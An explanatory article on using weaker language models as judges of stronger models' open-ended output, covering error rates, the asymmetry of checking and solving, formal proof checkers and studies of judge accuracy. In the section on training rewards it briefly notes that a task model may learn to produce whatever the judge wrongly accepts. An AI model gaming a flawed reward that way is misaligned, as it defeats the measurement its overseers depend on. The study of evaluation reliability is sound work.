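# Using a Weaker Model to Judge a Stronger Model's Open-Ended Work

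## What a judge model is and why it is often weaker than the model it scores

A judge model is a large language model that scores the output of another model, called the task model. Developers and researchers use judges in place of a human expert who would otherwise have to read every answer. This practice, usually called "LLM-as-a-judge", is used to fill in leaderboards, compare two versions of a product, choose among several drafts, or supply rewards while training a new model. The judge is often cheaper than the task model and worse at the task, so whether its scores are meaningful depends on which mistakes it makes and how often.

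People use judges for open-ended tasks, where no program or fixed answer key can settle whether an output is right. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words an answer shares with a reference text, and *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that they often miss coherence and creativity. The *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks language models, includes some tests that need a judge and some that don't. Terminal-Bench 4.0 doesn't need one, because every task comes with its own test suite. In GDP.pdf, the task model answers a professional question about a long document in free text, and a judge checks the answer against written criteria, of which there are 1,275 across 100 tasks. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 exam questions, has an answer key, so the judge only decides whether a free-text answer matches it,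 which is much easier. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) sensibly uses judges only for criteria that no deterministic program can compute.

### From prompt to verdict

A program fills a template with the task, the task model's output and the scoring criteria (the rubric), and sometimes adds a reference answer. The judge then generates text. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the judge writes out its reasoning and ends with one word, correct or incorrect. Code then turns the judge's text into a structured verdict, a step that *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) includes in its general workflow. The code needs a rule for failures, since a judge can hit its length limit before reaching a verdict. *Variation in Verification* counts such a case as half an acceptance. For GDP.pdf, Artificial Analysis accepts a grading only when every criterion has a verdict.

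The judge may also have less information than the task model had, and using a stronger judge would not fix that. The GDP.pdf judge receives the question, the answer and one criterion, but not the document the question is about.

The simplest common form of verdict is pass or fail, either for the whole output or for each line of a rubric. Another is a score, say from 0 to 100. Scores are less fine-grained than they look. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score chat responses from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 distinct values, and about two thirds of the pairs of responses to the same prompt tied.

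The remaining form is a choice between two answers. *TrustJudge* (2025) reprints a typical prompt, with instructions to ignore the order and length of the responses, explain briefly, and finish with A or B for the better response or C for a tie. On 7,000 matched pairs, Landesberg found that asking for a direct choice cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9%. However, a preference doesn't show whether either answer is correct. Judgments in one form also can't be reliably converted into another. Li and colleagues note that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then prefer the second when it compares them directly.

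### Counting a judge's errors

The standard error rates apply to pass-or-fail verdicts, and choosing a cut-off turns a score into one. They also require expert labels, which are verdicts treated as the truth, whether they come from a qualified person, a program or a proof checker. Suppose a task model produces 100 outputs, 70 of them correct according to the expert labels, and a judge scores them all.

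| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Wrong | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

All the usual measures follow from these four cells.

| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | share of outputs that are correct | 70/100 = 0.70 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | share of correct outputs that the judge accepts | 63/70 = 0.90 |
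| True negative rate (TNR) | share of wrong outputs that the judge rejects | 18/30 = 0.60 |
| Balanced accuracy | average of TPR and TNR | 0.75 |
| Youden's J | TPR + TNR − 1 | 0.50 |
| Agreement | share of outputs where judge and expert label match | 81/100 = 0.81 |
| Judge bias | judge's pass rate minus true accuracy | 0.75 − 0.70 = +0.05 |

Agreement is the figure people quote most and the easiest to misread. A judge that accepted everything would agree with the experts on 70 of these outputs, yet its J would be zero because its verdicts carry no information. Agreement also depends on the mix of correct and wrong outputs. If the same judge scored a weaker task model, with 30 correct outputs and 70 wrong ones, agreement would fall from 0.81 to 0.69 even if TPR and TNR stayed the same. Nor does an agreement of 0.81 determine the size of the bias. The judge would report a pass rate of 89%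 if all 19 disagreements were wrong outputs that it accepted, but 51% if they were all correct outputs that it rejected.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show how this can lead someone to pick the wrong judge. Their example has 1,000 labelled responses, of which 8.3% break a safety policy. One judge catches 76% of the violations and another catches 57%, but the second raises fewer false alarms, so it wins on plain accuracy, 0.90 to 0.85. On balanced accuracy it loses, 0.75 to 0.81. They prefer balanced accuracy because of the formula that links the pass rate a judge reports to the true one:

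reported pass rate = TPR × true accuracy + (1 − TNR) × (1 − true accuracy)

In the table above, the reported accuracy is 0.90 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.75. A better task model with a true accuracy of 0.80 would have a reported accuracy of 0.80. The reported lead is J times the real lead, so ten points shrink to five. This assumes that the judge has the same TPR and TNR on both models, which is often false because wrong answers from stronger task models tend to be harder to catch.

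### Three uses of a verdict

How much these errors matter depends on how the verdicts are used. When they are used to measure a model, only the total matters. The judge accepted 12 wrong outputs and rejected 7 correct ones, so the errors partly cancel and the published score is five points too high. A judge that made many more errors could still produce the correct total if it made equal numbers of each kind.

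When a judge picks the best of several answers, its errors can't cancel out within a single choice. In the table, 63 of the 75 accepted outputs are correct, so filtering raises accuracy from 70% to 84%. This doesn't show that the judge can pick the best answer to a given prompt, because the outputs answer many different prompts. A judge could get a good part of its J by accepting everything on easy prompts and rejecting everything on hard ones, which wouldn't help it choose between answers to the same prompt. Landesberg measured the effect on 5,000 prompts with four candidate responses each. The judge's scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would find acceptable. Within a prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and choosing the response with the top score captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect choice would bring over a random pick. The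 exact percentage is somewhat uncertain because Landesberg used the reference scores as they came with the dataset. The improvement was small because about three quarters of the variation in the judge's scores lay between prompts, where it doesn't help with selection.

In training, the judge's verdict becomes a reward that changes the task model. With the judge in the table, 12 of every 75 rewards would go to wrong outputs. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, argue that false acceptances do more harm than false rejections, because a false acceptance teaches the model that flawed reasoning is fine, while a false rejection only withholds reward from a good answer. That seems right for scattered errors, but it understates the harm done by a judge that regularly rejects one valid style of answer, because training would then steer the model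 away from that style. The task model may also learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

### Why the judge is usually the weaker model

The most ordinary reason to use a weaker judge is cost. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists the company's most capable generally available model at $8 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic launched its small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, at $1 and $5. If each verdict uses 5,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, 100,000 verdicts cost about $8,000 with the large model and $1,000 with the small one. Judging can cost more than the work being judged. In one experiment in *Beyond Leaderboards*, 1,802 judge calls cost more than twice as much as the file conversions being evaluated.

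Speed is another reason to use a smaller judge, especially in training, where the next update may have to wait for the current batch of verdicts. A large model can be run faster, but at a higher price. Anthropic, for example, charges double for a mode of Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times faster.

Judges also fall behind because a leaderboard that changes its judge can no longer compare new scores with old ones, so its operators tend to keep the same judge while the task models improve. On AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, Artificial Analysis divides the rubric checks among Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and always gives a particular check to the same judge "to keep results comparable". Those three judges score every newer model on the rubric, including Fable 5.2. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, still uses GPT-4.1, which dates from early 2025,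 as its grader. These decisions are reasonable, but they widen the gap between judge and task model a little with every release.

When the newest model is also the best, no stronger model exists to judge it, however much money or time a grader has. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) focuses on this case, in which the new model is probably better than its judge in at least some ways. Graders outside the leading laboratories also cannot use the models those laboratories have not released. Released models can be restricted too. Security teams have to apply for the advanced cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos 5.2, and Fable 5.2's safeguards block many questions on biology and cybersecurity or route them to older Opus models. A grader who chose Fable 5.2 to judge answers in those fields might get a weaker judge than planned.

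### How large the gap is

The capability gap is the difference between how well the task model and the judge solve the same tasks themselves. Elasky and colleagues measured it directly for five pairs of models by giving both models the tasks and comparing their solve rates. The gap varied widely between pairs. On competitive programming problems, gpt-oss-120B solved 67.7% and its judge, gpt-oss-20B, solved 59.0%, a gap of 8.7 percentage points. On the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%, a gap of 50 points.

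Model size is a rougher stand-in, useful when nobody has run the tasks. It can mislead even within one set of experiments. The two gpt-oss models differ sixfold in size and by about nine points in solve rate. Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B differ by about as many points, but only 3.5-fold in size. For most closed models, the developers do not publish a size.

A grader, however, mainly needs to know how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones, which means measuring its TPR and TNR on labelled outputs. Solve rate is a fair guide to this on average. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 between task accuracy and judging accuracy on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and code. Zhou and colleagues also found a strong overall link across 15 models, but it varied with problem difficulty. On medium problems, balanced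 accuracy rose almost linearly with the judge's solve rate, while on hard mathematics problems it levelled off around 0.65, and better solvers judged only slightly better.

The gap between how well models write and how well they judge is sharpest in mathematical proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had models write proofs and also judge 888 proofs that experts had labelled. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote better undergraduate proofs than DeepSeek-V4-Pro (59.0 against 54.0) and tied with it at doctoral level, but was clearly worse as a judge. Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of invalid ones, for a J of 0.34. DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepted 78.1% of valid proofs and rejected 70.6% of invalid ones, for a J of 0.49. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a much smaller model that scored 27.0 on the undergraduate proofs, had almost exactly the same J as Opus 4.8.

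Part of the explanation is that a single score for judging skill combines how well a model catches errors with how well it recognizes valid work. Kong and colleagues tested this on a subset of 31 problems, which is small enough that the results call for some caution. Models that were better at writing proofs tended to catch more errors (a rank correlation of 0.784 with TNR) but accept fewer valid proofs (−0.492 with TPR), and some rejected valid proofs over trivial issues. The two tendencies offset each other, so proof-writing skill had a correlation of only 0.214 with the overall judging score. Models also don't always use their abilities when judging. *S2J* (2025) found that they often misjudge answers to problems they can solve.

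A model can also be better at checking work than at producing it. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to difficult open-ended mathematics problems, and each agreed with the human annotators on a larger share of steps than it had written correctly. This is easier than it sounds, because a model that approved every step would agree with the annotators on exactly the share it had written correctly. Still, all three models did better than that, so a low solve rate does not by itself disqualify a model as a judge.

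## Deciding whether an answer is easier to check than to produce

The main argument for using a weaker judge is that checking work takes less skill than doing it. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives two examples. Solving a Sudoku means trying many candidates against the rules, but anyone can confirm that a finished grid obeys them. A site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but finding out whether it works is quick.

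A Sudoku solution can be checked completely by confirming that all nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes are correct. Clicking through a website is a less complete check, because it shows that the features a visitor tried work, but not whether strangers can read the visitor's private messages. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with logic bugs, which are conflicts between what software does and the implicit rules for how it should work. Ordinary testing tends to miss these bugs because they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect, so somebody has to know the rule and think of testing it.

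### Certificates and the travelling salesman

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems take, has precise terms for this difference. It deals largely with decision problems, which are questions with a yes or no answer, such as "does this Sudoku have a solution?" A decision problem belongs to the class NP if every yes answer has a certificate, meaning extra information that lets a checker confirm the answer with little work. More exactly, there must be a fast checking program V such that, for every instance x,

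the answer for x is yes ⇔ some short certificate w makes V(x, w) accept

"Short" and "fast" mean that the length of w and the running time of V grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of x. For Sudoku, w is the filled-in grid. The definition covers only yes answers. If a Sudoku has no solution, there is no filled-in grid to check, and the evidence may be a long record of failed attempts.

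A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. This makes it at least as hard to solve as anything in NP, but does not imply that its answers are easy to check. The halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops, is NP-hard, and no program can answer it in every case.

In the travelling salesman problem, a salesman has to visit a set of cities and return to the start. Suppose a task model proposes a tour of 20 cities. A checker can confirm that the tour is under 100 km by making sure it visits every city once and adding up 20 distances. Confirming that it is the shortest tour is much harder because that depends on every other tour too. There are 19!/2 possible tours, or about 6 × 10¹⁶, and a computer that measured a billion of them a second would need almost two years. Cleverer algorithms can find the shortest tour of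 20 cities quickly, but a checker that runs one has solved the problem itself and barely needed the proposed answer. Nobody knows a general way to give a short, easily checked proof that a tour is the shortest, although a single shorter tour is enough to prove that it isn't.

A weaker claim, that a tour is close to the shortest, can still have a certificate. Every tour uses two roads at each city, one to arrive and one to leave. So if a checker adds up the lengths of the two shortest roads at each city, 40 lengths in all, and halves the total (because each road has two ends), no tour can be shorter than the result. This bound is often well below the length of the best tour, but the task model can do the extra work of finding a tighter one. If it supplies a proven lower bound of 95 km with its 100 km tour, the tour is at most 5/95, or about 5%, longer than the best one.

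Questions such as "is this a good plan?" or "is this design safe?" often resemble "is it the shortest?" A good plan has to compare well with the alternatives, including ones nobody wrote down, and a safe design has to survive every input, not only those someone tried. Proofs are somewhat easier to check because all their steps are on the page. But a step in ordinary mathematical prose can skip an argument that the judge then has to reconstruct. This is slow for human experts too. Labelling the proof steps in *Hard2Verify* took more than 500 hours.

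### The dispute over whether checking is easier

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that checking an answer is not generally easier than producing one, and that people think it is because they consider a biased selection of problems. They often have in mind the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which says that some problems with quickly checkable answers cannot be solved quickly. But NP contains only problems whose yes answers are easy to check, so the conjecture supports only the much narrower claim that checking is easier than solving among problems where checking is easy. Wentworth gives the halting problem as a counterexample, since writing a program that halts is trivial but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

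Critics replied that someone who asks for a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt. One critic compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Measuring a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require very precise instruments, but the customer can just ask for a taller one. Others pointed out that whoever produces the answer can attach the reasons for it. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but confirming from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors is hard. If the primes are attached, the check requires only one multiplication and two primality tests.

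The critics' opponents replied that the main difficulty is not borderline cases but answers that seem obviously fine and aren't. An adversary will look for such answers, and a checker has to cope with whatever it receives. On this view, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss things. The critics accepted that confirming the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software. But they argued that a correct report of a vulnerability is easy to confirm, if necessary by carrying out the attack, and they asked for examples of flaws that stay hard to recognize once pointed out. Their opponents answered that people would mostly fail to notice such flaws, so a lack of examples is weak evidence. Another participant added that fixing one reported flaw after another never gives a reason to believe that none are left.

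The critics' case is stronger for delegating work than for grading it. Someone who delegates loses little by sending back an unclear answer. But when a grader is measuring a model's accuracy, every correct answer that the judge rejects as too hard to follow lowers the true positive rate and therefore the reported score. The point about vulnerability reports also applies only once somebody has found the flaw, and a judge working alone has to find it first.

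One participant argued on more theoretical grounds that checking can't be harder than solving if the checker can use any valid method, because the checker could ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. That is true when the checker and the solver have the same abilities, but the argument doesn't apply when the judge is weaker than the task model.

### Experiments with language models

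Complexity theory counts the steps of a machine that makes no mistakes, but a language model can get even a short check wrong. In *Networks of Networks*, Davis, Hanin and colleagues (2024) tested whether checking is still easier for such models. GPT-4o, then a leading model, correctly factored products of two three-digit primes 3.7% of the time, but it could tell whether a proposed factorization was right about 90% of the time. They then had it make ten attempts at each number and used a second copy to choose the first attempt it judged correct. They reported that accuracy rose to 36.6%.

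The improvement is believable, but the exact figure is hard to reconcile with the other reported numbers. With a 3.7% success rate per attempt, ten independent attempts include a correct one at most about 31% of the time. The judge accepted 97% of correct factorizations and rejected only about 90% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it would therefore accept 36 of the 37 correct ones along with about 96 wrong ones, and only 27% of the accepted answers would be right. That would still be several times better than 3.7%, but it shows that a judge with respectable error rates can accept mostly wrong answers when correct ones are rare. A program could have checked the factorizations by multiplying, without any of these errors.

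On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Davis and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo with three attempts per question. Overall accuracy rose from 81.2% to 84.0%. It rose by 8.8 points in abstract algebra and 8.7 in formal logic, but by only 0.2 in world religions, and it fell slightly in high school geography. The judge did not help at all when the task was to guess a number that a program had picked at random, which left it nothing to check. In all these experiments, the same model answered and judged, so the results show that a model can find checking easier than solving. They don't show whether a weaker model could have done the checking.

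*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern across 37 models and nine benchmarks. The study measured verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the task model's accuracy (0.84 − 0.70 = 0.14 for the judge in the earlier example of 100 outputs). Mathematical and logical tasks gave the largest gains. Models gained least from checking their own answers, and better solvers did not gain more. Lu and colleagues suspect that newer reasoning models already do much of the checking while solving. The Qwen3 models showed signs of checking themselves in 96% of their outputs, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models. If this explanation is right, a quick second look by the same model adds little, and a judge from a different family is a better choice.

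Facts are a separate case because a model may recognize a fact it cannot recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. Tests during training showed that the models could tell the right answer from a wrong one before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they quickly lost the ability to produce the answers but kept much of the ability to recognize them. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed the same order of learning on real data, including share prices and basketball scores. The tiny gains on geography and religion are consistent with this because MMLU lists the possible answers. Answering it is already largely a matter of recognition, so a judge has little to add.

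When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a changed version of a fact, the models stopped producing the old answer but still accepted it as correct, along with the new one. A judge in this state would pass an outdated answer about, for example, who runs a company, and its own correct answer to the question would not reveal the problem.

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* (ICLR 2026) contradicts the main argument more directly. Across several benchmarks and model families, models were often less accurate at judging solutions than at solving the same tasks, which included multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. They were more reliable at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting wrong ones, and they missed small local errors in solutions that were almost right. The result depends partly on which wrong solutions the models saw, since an absurd answer is easier to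 reject than a near miss. But strong task models tend to produce near misses, so these are the more relevant test for a weak judge. Giving the models explicit criteria improved their judging.

Judging also looks easier than it is when the answer is a list. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, gave models 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models either judged the words one at a time or listed all those that fit. The score was F1, which runs from zero to one and falls when a model includes wrong items or leaves out right ones. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, all answering without reasoning first, judging scores rose with size from 0.60 to 0.77 and listing scores from 0.26 to 0.48. Letting GPT-5.1 reason shrank the gap between its judging and listing scores from 0.26 to 0.01.

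That supports the idea that judging is easier, but only for one item at a time. Checking that a list is complete means considering everything that was left out, much as checking that a tour is the shortest means considering all the other possible tours. When Chen and colleagues planted errors in lists, models detected wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. Approving every item in a list of risks or side effects therefore doesn't establish that the list is complete.

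### Formal proof checkers

For mathematics and some properties of software, a formal proof checker can largely remove the need for a skilled judge. The task model writes its proof in a language such as Lean, which is precise enough for a program to check every step. The proof then serves as a complete certificate. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if the model invents nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people can examine closely.

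In October 2026 this worked on a proof far too long for any judge to read. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days and found 34 noteworthy problems in the published record that they had to resolve. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented a 13-million-line proof that Claude wrote in 11 days. Human experts had needed months to check the first proof of that theorem, a 129-page paper.

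Software can have certificates of this kind too. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), but nobody has to read them to know that they are valid.

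Someone still has to read the statement that the proof establishes. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and is false. It says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3, but in Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone would discover this mistake, because no proof of a false statement can pass the checker. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of it. For example, a version that covered only the case a = b would be far easier to prove than Fermat's theorem.

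Some formal statements are much harder than others to compare with the intended ones. A mathematician who knows Lean can check the statement of Fermat's theorem at a glance. For the classification, the relevant definitions run to about 5,600 lines, and the Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The post treats the existence of the proof as the strongest evidence that the statement is right, which makes sense because a wrong entry in the list would probably have made the theorem false.

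OpenAI released 290 theorems with accompanying Lean code in October 2026, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a judge that gives credit for "comes with a Lean proof" would be wrong about those. Xena also mentions two practical limits. Checking Anthropic's Fermat proof took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and Lean has had a soundness bug, the kind of error that can let a checker accept an invalid proof.

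With software, the formal statement usually covers much less than a user wants. Anthropic's proofs apply to 239 test entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes and a modelled computer, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They address whether a program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A program can exit normally and still return the wrong result. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the specification, the model of the system and the assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification services, but the examples from mathematics support their argument. A weak judge may be able to compare a short formal statement with a request in English, but it is much less likely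 to be able to do so with thousands of lines of definitions.

### Sorting the claims in an answer

Before choosing a judge, a grader can break the task into the claims a good answer would make and ask how each could be checked. It helps to do this for individual tasks as well as whole subjects, because Zhou and colleagues found that even within one subject, correct answers are easier to confirm on easy problems.

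If a program can settle a claim, the grader should run the program, but tests written by a model need checking first. Chen and colleagues found that models that were fairly good at judging code wrote test suites that accepted only 19–42% of correct solutions, because the tests imposed requirements that were not in the task. Discarding every suite that rejected a known correct solution cut false rejections from 58–92% to 5% or less, but left only 5–39% of the suites. Many of the discarded suites could be repaired. Running a reference solution and copying its results into the tests increased the number of usable suites by a factor of 3 to 11.

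Where no program can settle the claim directly, the task model may be able to supply a certificate, and the prompt should ask for one. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to retrieve one number from a particular table in each of a million PDFs. To verify any answer, a person would have to open that PDF and find the table again. If each answer has to include the page, row and column, the judge can look there directly, though it still can't rule out that another table in the same PDF was the right one. For a claim that something is wrong, the certificate is usually a counterexample, such as an input that crashes the program. An answer whose certificate is missing or fails the check is unconfirmed, and a grader who counts it as wrong will underestimate the model.

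Claims that are too large for a certificate can often be split into parts that a weak judge can handle, such as the steps of a derivation, but errors add up across the parts. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of good steps, independently of each other, it will approve every step of a correct 20-step proof only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The parts can also all be right while the answer leaves something out, so the judge has to check separately for anything missing, which judges do badly.

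Whatever remains requires a judgement that the judge may be unable to make. Yang puts translation in this group, because checking a translation properly means translating the text again. Yang therefore considers it circular to add a second model as a checker, since the second model faces nearly the same problem as the first. In some of these cases, the judge can compare the response with an official answer instead, but many open-ended tasks have no such answer.

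For a task model that plans a delivery round through 20 shops, the sorting might look like this:

| Claim | How to settle it | What the judge has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The round visits every shop once | A program compares the stops with the list of shops | Nothing |
| It is under 100 km | A program adds up the distances | Nothing |
| It is within about 5% of the shortest round | The task model supplies a lower bound of 95 km and its derivation, and a program checks them | Nothing, if the bound holds |
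| Every delivery arrives on time | The task model lists driving and unloading times, and a program adds them up | Whether each assumed time is realistic |
| The drivers will find the round acceptable | No program or certificate | The whole question |

The grader should report results for the last two rows separately, because a single average would obscure these two doubtful checks among the three reliable ones. Only the doubtful checks need expert labels to show whether the judge's verdicts are informative.

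## Measuring a judge's errors and their effect on scores and rankings

Comparing a judge's verdicts with expert labels takes only simple arithmetic. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates TPR and the false positive rate (1 − TNR) by counting verdicts in a small labelled set. Choosing which outputs to label and getting enough labels is harder.

### Collecting and labelling outputs

The outputs in the labelled set should come from the task model that the judge is going to score. Planting errors in good answers or reusing another model's labelled set takes less work, but a judge can be excellent at catching those errors and still miss the ones the task model tends to make. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) therefore calls for testing a judge with the task model's own errors. A grader who wants to compare two task models needs a labelled set for each.

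Only wrong outputs count toward the estimate of TNR, and a good task model produces few of them. Suppose a grader labels 200 outputs from a model that is 90% accurate. About 20 will be wrong, and if the judge rejects 10 of those, the 95% confidence interval for TNR runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Estimating TNR to within 10 percentage points either way takes about 100 wrong outputs, so the grader would have to label about 1,000 outputs from this model, or about 330 from a model that is 70% accurate.

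Tasks with an answer key are an easier place to start, because a program can label thousands of outputs and the grader can pick out as many wrong ones as needed. This selection would distort agreement but not TPR or TNR, since each of those rates is calculated from only correct outputs or only wrong ones. But a judge's error rates on exam questions may not carry over to open-ended work.

The grader should also sort the tasks by difficulty, for example by running several models on each task and recording what share succeed. Otherwise, when a judge's error rates differ between two task models, nobody can tell whether the judge treats the models differently or the models fail on different tasks.

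The two rates should be reported separately because judges can err in either direction. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judges, 60–65% of the errors made by the best three were acceptances of wrong answers. *VerifierBench* (2026) found the opposite when 19 models wrote programs to check the work of AI agents. Every model's programs had a lower TPR (21.1% to 70.2%) than TNR (79.2% to 96.3%). On one group of tasks, the programs that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote accepted 0.0% of attacks but only 23.0% of valid solutions.

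### How errors vary with the problem, the task model and the judge

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues made these measurements with 15 models, each acting as both task model and judge. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The 12 benchmarks contained 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 natural-language reasoning problems, all with known answers. Each model attempted every problem 64 times, and the researchers measured each problem's difficulty by the average success rate across the models. The judges saw eight answers per model and problem, four correct and four wrong where possible, without the reference answer.

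TPR fell steadily from the easiest quarter of problems to the hardest, in all three subjects and across model families. TNR showed no consistent trend. A low score on a hard test may therefore be partly due to the judge rejecting correct answers.

The second finding was that judges caught a smaller share of wrong solutions when the task model was stronger. To keep the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues calculated TNR only on problems that every task model had got wrong at least once. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge in mathematics, TNR was 0.68 on solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.17 on solutions by Qwen3-32B. The pattern held in all three subjects and for nearly every judge. TPR was mostly above 0.7 and rose a little with the strength of the task model, so judges came closer to accepting everything as task models got stronger.

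Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as judges and found that the gap between their true negative rates (the share of wrong answers each rejected) narrowed as the model being judged got stronger. On Qwen2.5-72B's answers to the language reasoning problems, both judges rejected fewer than half of the wrong answers, and Qwen2.5-7B rejected slightly more than GPT-4o.

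The third finding was that a judge's own problem-solving skill matters most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard problems, greater skill helped slightly in mathematics and not at all in the other two subjects. On easy problems, balanced accuracy rose with the judge's solve rate up to about 0.9, but above that, judges with nearly the same solve rate differed widely in accuracy. Anyone choosing among strong judges for easy tasks therefore has to measure their judging accuracy directly.

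### Why judges make these errors

Zhou and colleagues suggest that judges reject correct answers to hard problems because they solve the problem themselves and compare results. In one of their examples, two people each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. The first person moves a random ball into the second person's bag, and the second then moves a random ball back. The chance that the bags end up matching is 1/3, because the second bag holds six balls after the first move and two of them are the right colour to return. GPT-4o, the judge, calculated 1/5 and rejected a correct answer.

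This habit can make a judge less accurate than a coin toss. If a judge always gets a three-option question wrong and accepts only answers that match its own, it rejects every correct answer, so its TPR is zero. A wrong answer from the task model matches the judge's wrong answer about half the time, so TNR is 0.5 and balanced accuracy is 0.25. With ten options, two wrong answers rarely match, so TNR is about 0.89 and balanced accuracy is 0.44. Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracy below 0.5 on the hardest language reasoning problems, some of which have only three options.

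They propose a different cause for the errors that judges miss in strong models' answers. Weak models tend to contradict themselves, while strong models tend to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it. One problem asked for the chance that two people, each picking at random from the first six primes, choose numbers with an even sum. Llama-3.1-8B correctly noted that a 2 and an odd prime give an odd sum, but then counted that case as even and got a probability of 1. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, noticed the contradiction and worked out the right answer, 13/18. GPT-4o overlooked the case in which both people pick 2, then reasoned consistently to 25/36. The same judge accepted this answer and repeated the mistake in its explanation.

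These are a few chosen examples, so they make the two causes plausible but don't show how much of the effect each explains. The primes example is still informative because the judge was able to solve the problem but didn't use that ability when the reasoning it was given looked sound.

### Whether newer judges do better

Most of those models are now old, and few reason at length before answering. But when Zhou and colleagues repeated the tests with two Qwen3 judges in reasoning mode, TNR still fell as the task models got stronger.

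*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) studied 35 coding agents on 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that has agents repair real software and uses each project's own tests to check whether the repairs work. The agents all used the same simple program for running commands but differed in their models and settings. They resolved between 20.0% and 77.6% of the issues. Three judges saw each issue and the proposed patch but not the test results.

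| Judge | Median TPR | Median TNR | Lowest and highest TNR for any agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 90.4% | 34.3% | 5.0% and 92.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 86.9% | 34.0% | 10.0% and 90.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 77.8% | 60.0% | 31.0% and 98.0% |

GPT-6 Sol caught far more bad patches than the other two judges, but it also rejected more good ones. For all three judges, TNR varied so much between agents that a single TNR per judge would be nearly useless.

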